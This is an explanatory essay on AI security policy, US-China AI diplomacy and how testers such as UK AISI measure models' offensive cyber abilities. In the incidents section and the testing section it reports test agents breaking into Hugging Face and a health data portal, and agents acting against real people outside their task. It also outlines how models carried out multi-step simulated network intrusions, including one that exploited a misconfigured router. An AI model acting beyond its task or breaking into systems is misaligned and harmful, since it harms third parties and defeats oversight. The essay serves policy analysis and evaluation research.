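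His second concern was that secrets, defence contracts and Pentagon budget lines would be very hard to undo. The record so far is mixed. Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, so a government can withdraw at least some security claims quickly. Spending may last longer. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon wants to pay for its AI arsenal with mandatory funds, which do not depend on the usual annual vote in Congress.

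The third cost, conflict and unequal access, is the easiest to check, at least in part. The June export control directive cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by suspending the two models for all customers. Allies saw that they could lose a frontier model overnight. But security policy is only one reason for unequal access. Leicht points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already restricted their best cyber models, and that serving each new customer takes scarce computing power. Poorer countries might wait longer for the best models even if security agencies were not involved.

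There is less evidence about conflict. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that if the United States treats frontier AI only as something to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between an American laboratory and the government as containment. This is a forecast of how Chinese officials would react, and it does not show that American policy has made war more likely.

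The fourth drawback Leicht predicted was damage to the American AI industry. The directive harmed one company, Anthropic, by taking two of its products off the market. He had predicted broader damage, including less competition and a loss of private investment, but there is little sign of that yet. The fifth drawback was new safety risks, because companies or armies racing for military advantage might neglect safety. Nobody can check this properly while private companies still do the development, because there is no government-run project to compare them with.

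### A software flaw as a defect or a weapon

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor civilian policy for a more general reason. They think governments that treat AI as a risk to manage, rather than a threat from an enemy, will find it easier to cooperate and to sustain their policies over the long term.

Suppose a model finds an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use. If officials treat the flaw as a product defect, the tester tells the software maker privately and gives it time to write a fix. The maker then warns its customers, and a regulator can ask why the maker's checks missed the problem. If officials treat the flaw as a weapon, an intelligence agency may classify it and use it to spy on a rival country whose hospitals or ministries run the same software. Meanwhile, hospitals at home stay exposed until someone else finds the flaw.

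Leicht expects this conflict to arise with frontier models. An agency such as the NSA may hold a stock of software flaws that the makers don't know about. It would want to learn which of those flaws a new model can find, so that it could use them before its targets installed the repairs. Testers need some secrecy under the defect approach too, because publishing a flaw before the repair exists helps criminals, but that secrecy ends when customers are safe.

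Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also ask why officials choose one approach over the other. Rivalry between states and the missions of defence bodies both encourage talk of threats. Civilian departments already have rules and inspectors, so they tend to turn an alarming problem into routine work. If this is right, putting a security agency in charge of AI also makes officials more likely to see the next problem as a threat. The evidence is only suggestive. Militarisation made up 43.7% of the codings in one Congressional Research Service report in their sample, but that report was about AI and national security, so a high figure is expected. They also found more threat language in the first Trump administration than under Biden, but had too few documents to separate the effect of the agency from that of the president.

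They acknowledge that risk management has problems too. Unlike a threat, which can end when an enemy gives up, a risk may need watching forever, and constant warnings can make people feel permanently unsafe. They hope AI will eventually become part of normal politics, but admit that rivalry between great powers makes this difficult, because states would have to trust each other enough to manage risks openly.

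### Who decides about access

RUSI, a London think tank on defence and security, took up the question of access soon after the June directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that frontier AI deserves attention from security officials. But it objects that a few people increasingly decide "in the register of national security" who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

The commentary compares two ways for a government to get access to a model. The EU's AI Act publicly sets out the powers of the European Commission's AI Office to request information, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government may see a model before anyone else if the model passes a classified threshold. A company or an ally can't easily dispute a test with a secret threshold. The order allows thirty days for early access, and RUSI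 asks whether a cyber review needs that long or whether thirty days was just what the two sides could agree on.

Secret criteria also leave each company to bargain alone. A company that has just been called a supply chain risk can't easily refuse a "voluntary" request. RUSI thinks that with shared, published standards, companies could cite them when officials ask for more, and outside testers would know what access to expect. At present, "trusted partner" is a political label that doesn't specify what the partner can do with the model.

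Other countries are already looking for alternatives to American models. British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, have announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Restrictions meant to protect American influence may weaken it if they push customers towards Chinese models. Becoming independent won't be easy for these countries, though. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a shared "third stack" of open models and varied hardware for middle powers, but says they would probably struggle to agree on standards and warns that Washington might try to break up the effort with separate deals.

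RUSI acknowledges a weakness in the European example. AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Publishing the rules makes government power easier to challenge without making companies keen to cooperate. RUSI has a stake in the remedy, since its taskforce has been developing standards for secure access.

### *The LLM Mirage*

Economic interests can also influence policy through technical rules. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. Biden's 2023 order, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials like such thresholds because they can count chips and inspect data centres, while intentions and likely uses are much harder to measure.

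Gupta and Reddie argue that the thresholds soon became subject to commercial bargaining. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that limited exports of advanced chips and model weights. Within four months, under a new president, it announced it would withdraw the framework because of the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy. In December the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a share of the revenue. Nobody had defined the "weaponisation" that the controls were supposed to prevent, so the sales could go ahead without evidence that they were safe.

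A clear definition might not have changed the outcome, because a new administration with different priorities could have ignored it. But these reversals count against Leicht's fear that security measures are always hard to undo, since governments can drop them quickly when powerful companies want them gone. The rules also favour large companies while they last, because small laboratories find it harder to pay for reporting and secure facilities.

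Thresholds based on computing power can also miss real weapons. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, running on cheap hardware. A small model trained on Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset, can recognise radar and missile equipment on American destroyers. Gupta and Reddie would therefore define weaponisation by its effects. A system would count if someone deliberately used it to cause harm or gain an unequal advantage in conflict, or if, with little modification, it could do either or substantially help. A crop-monitoring model that needed major retraining before it could find military targets would not count.

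Gupta and Reddie wrote this before Mythos appeared, and they may have underestimated the largest models. RUSI notes that the most capable closed models have at times been decisively better at offensive cyber tasks, though their lead over open-weight models has narrowed. Executive Order 14409 partly follows Gupta and Reddie's advice by measuring cyber capability instead of computing power, but it keeps the threshold secret, while they wanted public tests that independent researchers could contest. The phrase "asymmetric advantage" in their definition could cover software that improves military logistics, and officials could stretch it to almost anything an army finds useful.

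### Are civilian agencies strong enough?

Defenders of the security approach can reply that the existing civilian regulator falls well short of this ideal. ABC News puts the American testing centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The American centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre cannot order a company to delay a model. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House in October, and a White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

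Supporters of civilian policy can answer that governments chose to keep the centre weak. The Pentagon requested $2.2 billion for AI research and development alone, 220 times the centre's annual budget. Britain's institute shows that a civilian ministry can run a much larger operation, and NIST's agreements already allow testing in classified settings, so civilian testers can use secret information without working for a spy agency. NIST also continues its ordinary measurement work, and Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it launched a service in July that grades models on exclusive data. None of this helps an official who has to decide about a dangerous model next month, because building an experienced staff takes time even with new money, and the NSA already has one.

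A regulator that thinks only about careless manufacturers would miss the dangers that come from hostile states. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an attack on about thirty targets. Working out who was behind such an attack and what they wanted is intelligence work, so a civilian agency would need help from intelligence officers. That does not mean those officers should decide which hospitals or companies may use the model.

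### Civilian leadership with security advice

Several proposals put a civilian body in charge and give security agencies a supporting role. Gupta and Reddie want the NIST centre to design and run the tests. Companies would bring their models to a secure computing facility, cut off from outside networks, within the National AI Research Resource, a public research programme. The results would determine the Commerce Department's export thresholds. If testers found that a few ordinary chips could carry out a dangerous cyber task, for instance, the department would have to update its rules at once. Independent researchers and civil society groups would help govern the system, which would publish overall results and withhold only narrow details for security reasons.

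Gupta and Reddie recognise that a central facility could become a bottleneck, and that developers could train models to do well on known tests. RUSI proposes a more modest plan that could start sooner. Governments would first agree on a common vocabulary for access, publish what triggers a review and disclose minimum information about each one. They could still keep some national security reviews secret, but would follow a shared template that other countries could adapt.

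These arrangements depend on who prevails when the civilian body and the NSA disagree. Suppose the civilian body wants to publish a finding, and the NSA objects that this would reveal a flaw American spies are using. If the NSA can always block publication, it controls that part of the testing, even if the civilian body is formally in charge. A civilian body with real authority would be able to demand written reasons, set a date for the secrecy to end, and appeal to someone outside both agencies.

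The American centre would also need protection from the White House. Some people think moving its staff closer to the president could bring it more influence and money, according to ABC News, while critics fear officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry. A law giving the centre a fixed budget and a duty to publish would protect its findings better than its current place in the Commerce Department does.

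## The case for treating advanced AI as a danger shared by all states

A national testing centre, whether run by a civilian department or a spy agency, answers to one government and can't stop another country from building a model that nobody can control. Some people therefore want governments to treat advanced AI as a danger to everyone that rivals have to limit together, because no country can keep it out alone.

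### Protecting humanity instead of a state

Most security claims are about protecting a state. Buzan and Wæver, two of the founders of securitisation theory, wrote about macrosecuritisation, in which people claim to protect something larger, such as a civilisation, an ideology or humanity as a whole. This can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary national claim. During the Cold War, both superpowers built up their own armed forces and claimed that doing so defended the future of mankind.

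Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why states so often fail to take extraordinary action to protect humanity. He defended his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023). The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes his own summary of the argument.

In Sears's theory, governments hear two competing accounts of a dangerous technology. In one, the technology threatens everybody, so states should restrain themselves. In the other, the threat is a rival who gets it first, so each state should hurry to get ahead. With no world government to decide on humanity's behalf, the great powers choose between these accounts. Their choice depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups can sway the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. Sears found that efforts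 to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

He looked at episodes in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warned of a threat to all humanity and offered a way to survive it. They included warnings about the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming and biodiversity loss, as well as several attempts to control weapons. He counted an episode as a failure if states did too little to reduce or neutralise the danger. He studied three in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014.

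Only a few governments would need to agree for such an effort to succeed. In an earlier paper, Sears considered eight leading states and concluded that only China, Russia and the United States could threaten humanity's survival through nuclear war, climate change or AI.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

In 1944, before the first atomic bomb was built, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control. He expected an arms race if they kept the project secret, which they did. After Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some wanted a world government. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an atomic energy commission.

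In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The committee doubted that inspectors could police plants run by national governments. If only the authority were allowed to run such plants, finding any other would be a clear warning.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Under his version, which he put to the UN commission on 14 June, the United States would give up its bombs once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. In July, while the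 talks continued, American forces tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

At the end of December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote achieved nothing, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Much of this fits Sears's thesis. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes later research that builds on his work, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, Stalin seems never to have considered the idea, and both men mainly feared each other.

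But the case doesn't show that a stronger belief in the common danger would have saved the plan. Even if both leaders had been fully convinced that the bomb threatened humanity, Stalin would still have had to accept an American monopoly while the controls were set up, or Truman would have had to disarm before anyone could check Soviet plants. Each had a good reason to refuse to go first. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also criticize the existing explanations, calling them disparate and ad hoc. They look for an answer in how talk of existential threats presents humanity's time as limited.

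The failure was also hard to reverse. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) traces how states came to rely on nuclear weapons. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time most recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, and giving it up had become very hard. If AI follows the same course, governments will find limits easiest to adopt while the evidence for them is still disputed.

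### A weapon that rivals agreed to ban

The ban on biological weapons shows that rivals can agree on limits even during a cold war. President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

Concern for humanity was only part of the reason Nixon renounced biological weapons. His advisers thought they were unreliable on the battlefield and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. National security and concern for humanity supported the same policy, so the government did not have to choose between them. Lewis-Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish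 existential security* that, with nuclear weapons, the two kinds of security often overlap, and a state that neglects humanity's survival also puts its own at risk.

The convention had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The treaty did not end the American offensive programme either, because Nixon had already done so on his own.

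The two weapons cases support a weaker claim than Sears's. Rivals can agree to limit a weapon when they see little national advantage in it, but agreement is much harder when the weapon looks decisive. Governments expect a great deal from AI, which makes limits on it harder to agree on.

### Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner*

Gideon Futerman applied Sears's thesis to AI in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), a reply to Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly meant the risk that AI poses to everyone. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner had told the kind of story that led states to neglect the shared danger in Sears's cases.

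Aschenbrenner wanted America to build a lead and then use some of it to work on safety. Futerman doubted that a government would slow down once it saw AI as a matter of national survival. Security agencies can think they are in a race when they are far ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

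Futerman also thought Aschenbrenner's own assumptions made an agreement easier to reach. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have reason to attack before anyone finished building it, so both sides would be safer if neither built it. This is close to the reasoning behind MAIM, except that Futerman wanted the threat of force to support a moratorium. Negotiators would also have an advantage that Baruch lacked, because no country yet has superintelligence to give up.

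Another of his arguments is now out of date. He reasoned that if AGI needed a vast government project, states could easily stop it by not funding one. Private companies have since raised the money themselves, so a government that wanted a moratorium would have to take a profitable business away from them.

In one of several good objections to the essay, a reader pointed out that Aschenbrenner believes researchers could make superintelligence safe within months if they had a sufficient lead. If he is right, a lead of a year or two could protect everyone, including people in China, but it would be of little use if the problem takes decades or has no solution. Much of the dispute between the two men depends on this technical question, which can't be answered from Sears's history or Aschenbrenner's trend lines.

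Another reader objected to Futerman's claim that national security stories are dangerous "definitionally". Sears defines macrosecuritisation failure partly by its result, so any case counted as a failure is already one where states did too little. Showing that the national security story caused this requires separate evidence. Futerman agreed that he had put it badly, called the definition slippery, and said he could imagine states acting effectively even where macrosecuritisation failed. He still thought the case studies supported him. But they are few, and one of them, AI, has no outcome yet.

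In a third objection, one reader saw little hope for a moratorium with Donald Trump likely to return to office, and thought security officials were the people most likely to persuade Republicans to take AI's dangers seriously. Futerman replied that national security had a poor record with such threats and that Republicans cared about other things too. He also thought ordinary policy could provide much of what was needed, for instance through technical standards, model evaluations and better protection for model weights.

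### Why losing control differs from misuse

Misuse divides states because each can hope to use the dangerous capabilities itself. American officials may fear a Chinese model that can shut down power stations and still want an American one that can do the same. Misuse by terrorists is an exception, but most dangerous capabilities are also useful to armies and spies.

A lead over rivals doesn't protect a state from loss of control, which happens when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't correct or stop it. A system that escapes from a laboratory in California reaches American networks first, even if the United States is ahead of China. The leading state may face the danger sooner, because it builds the most capable systems.

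Smaller incidents have already made the shared danger less abstract. In 2026, OpenAI test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said that one had breached a government health data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, says an agent getting into websites without permission is a likely reason for the US or China to warn the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes such accidents from deliberate attacks with AI. A government has much more reason to report an accident, since reporting its own attack would mean confessing to it.

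Even if all states share the danger, their leaders may not all fear it. Leaders who trust their own engineers may think that only the other side will lose control. The risk may also look small each time a company takes another step. If each new generation of models carried a 1% chance of disaster, most people would probably accept that for a large gain, but over fifty generations the chance of at least one disaster would rise to about 40%. The research on nuclear lock-in describes the same problem, in which the danger in any one year seems low enough to leave to the next government.

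### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported their warning that AI could be a risk to all. The Council's permanent members include all three states that Sears identified as great powers, the audience that matters most in his theory. Because Altman and Amodei were among the people building the technology, they had unusual knowledge of it and an obvious interest in how governments respond.

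Two days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two sides had held their first exchange on AI during the latest round of trade consultations. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

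Neither president promised to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. That could be valuable, but some tests are much easier to share than others. A method for checking whether a model resists being switched off would make both countries safer, but a method for drawing out a model's best cyberattacks could help a rival build a better weapon.

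Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

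These agreements fall far short of macrosecuritisation in Sears's sense, because neither state has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become. Still, they show that two governments can discuss a common danger while competing intensely, which is more than a strict reading of his thesis would suggest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

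The incident channel also needs work before it can be very useful. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that gave an honest warning about an escaped system might reveal to a rival what the system can do.

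### Cheating, checking and emergency powers

An agreement to limit AI would be much harder to keep than a promise to talk. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, mutual restraint at 0 and an AI catastrophe at minus 9. If its rival holds back, the government gains by cheating if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 10%. If it expects the rival to cheat, it may race even when it thinks the danger is greater, because holding back would leave it exposed to the catastrophe and to a victorious rival. Persuading leaders that the danger is real can discourage them from cheating on a rival that holds back, but easing their fear that the rival will cheat requires some way to check what it is doing.

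Futerman thought surveillance could rule out a secret superintelligence project because the project would be so large. Inspectors could probably find the biggest data centres. They would have more trouble detecting better algorithms, a point Arnold made in arguing against MAIM. A state can sign a ban that nobody can check and then break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it kept developing germ weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

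Better checking creates a different problem. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but they ask in their subtitle whether this means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Governments can justify more extreme measures against a threat to everyone than against a threat to one country. They might search private computers, ban research or, as Yudkowsky proposed, bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Two or three great powers would decide when humanity was in danger, and most people would have no say in the decision.

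Futerman expected an effort to protect humanity to leave more room for ordinary policy than a national effort would, though he admitted the question needed much more work. He also pointed out that a moratorium on AGI would affect far fewer people than emergency measures against climate change. That is true while training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre. If a small group could one day train a dangerous model on ordinary hardware, enforcing the moratorium would mean watching anyone who owned a powerful computer.

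## How testers find the limits of a model, and what a weak test misses

Export controls, civilian regulation and a treaty between rivals all depend on knowing what a model can do. Testers can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities, but security officials worry most that they will miss a dangerous one. If a tester gives a model an hour and a few simple tools, and a criminal later gives it a week and better ones, the criminal may succeed at something the tester thought the model couldn't do.

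In 2026, a cap on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, partly hid an ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in UK AISI's tests. The institute has six cyber tasks that would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time but was less reliable on the sixth when each attempt was capped at 2.5 million tokens. When the institute removed the cap, the model solved the sixth task on every attempt.

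### From a threat to a score

Before testers can draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation, they have to decide who the attacker is, what they want and how much they can spend. A lone criminal with $50 and a foreign intelligence service call for different tests. For Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network so far, the institute imagined an intruder trying to take over a fictional company's research systems.

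Testers then turn the threat into tasks they can score. In a "capture the flag" challenge, for example, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

A real attack can take dozens of steps, and a model that is good at each one may still fail to finish. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it would complete a 32-step attack in only about 19% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish in about 52%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore greatly raise the completion rate, which is one reason to test whole attacks as well as separate skills.

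If the developer authorises it, testers run the model without its safeguards so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. But the resulting score does not measure what an ordinary customer can do with the public version.

The model also needs tools. In Zero Energy, the models worked from a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing software. Real attackers also have the internet, so UK AISI used to give its agents access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened the controls after some agents acted against real people outside their task. The institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models could not look anything up.

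The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, also affects the result. It passes information to the model, runs the model's commands and controls how much the model remembers. During a long attack, the record of earlier work can become too long for the model to read at once. One harness might delete the oldest part, while another might have the model summarize the record and continue.

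A test should also give the model about as much feedback on its progress as an attacker would have. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when it didn't. A hacker often gets such feedback automatically, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not find out for weeks that a step was wrong.

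### How much to spend

A larger token budget helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, compared the usual token budgets for several benchmarks with larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 points, though the gain varied widely between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved similarly. Nearly doubling an already large budget for a software engineering benchmark added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark hardly improved even with hundreds of times the usual budget.

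A token budget that was large enough for testing last year's models may be too small for newer ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study stopped improving relatively early as the token budget grew, while the later ones generally made use of the extra tokens. If testers keep the same small budget from one generation to the next, they may miss more of each new model's ability.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against tokens instead of a single score. They treat growth as weak if, at the end of the curve, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at the cap of 50 million tokens, so the tests established a minimum for each model's ability but not its limit. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the tools and harness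 the testers used.

Low token budgets can help testers compare models over time. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, UK AISI estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that each model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't estimate this length. A capped test can show how fast models are improving while understating what they could do for a determined attacker.

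The comparison with people also has weaknesses. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Even so, telling an official that a model can do a day's skilled work is more useful than saying it scored 73% on a test.

### What ten attempts can show

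Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. Over ten attempts, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and over 50 attempts, about a 92% chance. A tester who tried only once would probably see a failure and might conclude that the model was harmless.

Testers usually know a model's results and want to estimate its true success rate. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true rate could still be as high as about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound.

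| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 5% chance | Highest success rate still plausible if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 6% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

These figures depend on the attempts being independent, which they may not be. A model that lacks some crucial fact about the target's software may fail for the same reason every time. The tester would then learn little from another 40 attempts, and might learn more by changing the tools or the instructions.

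An attacker may not get 50 attempts at the same target. If a hospital's security staff notice the first failed attack, they can block the next one. But a criminal who only wants a ransom can try 50 different hospitals, because it doesn't matter which one pays. A 5% success rate would therefore be less worrying to a well-guarded hospital than to a government responsible for all hospitals.

### "The Last Ones"

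UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to see whether models could carry out an attack from beginning to end. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from one machine to another and reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

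UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

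Three completions against none is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better, because all three would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten even if the two models had been equally good. The average number of steps makes the difference more convincing because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

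In May UK AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The samples are too small to establish that the success rate doubled in a month. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. A difference of one run means little, as GPT-5.5's results also show. It finished in 2 of 10 attempts in the institute's earlier tests, according to The Decoder, while the institute's May figure was 3 of 10.

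A result on another network was more informative. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. One genuine success shows that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a model that fails ten times may still be capable of it. The April failures were especially hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial systems, so the testers could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial systems themselves.

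"The Last Ones" is also easier than a well-defended network because nobody is watching it for intruders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, and said it would build harder tests.

### A network with no planted way in

The harder test, Zero Energy, was ready by the end of the year. UK AISI built it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The simulated company had separate groups of systems for general business, management and research, automatic protection on its machines, and a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work. Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find, unlike the earlier ranges.

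The institute spent five months on the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

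A dozen runs can be enough when the results all agree. By the same kind of one-sided bound as before, twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true rate of at least 78% under these conditions. The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with unrestricted access to such a model could run it many times without a state's budget.

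A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The result therefore does not establish that they could have got past the outer defences. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and no security team was there to respond.

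On the other hand, the models had no internet access and no human to steer them, which probably held them back. The institute thinks a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the outcome as a rapid advance since April. That seems fair, given how completely the two Astra models beat a network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to beat. But nobody can calculate a success rate against real companies by simply balancing the unintended help and the missing tools.

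### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The clearest evidence of how much the harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scores compare how many actions the model and human players need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games.

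The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to select what to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets long.

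The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A weak set-up can hide ability and also waste money, because the model has to keep repeating reasoning it has already done.

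In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) explained that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of it. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later supported the main point.

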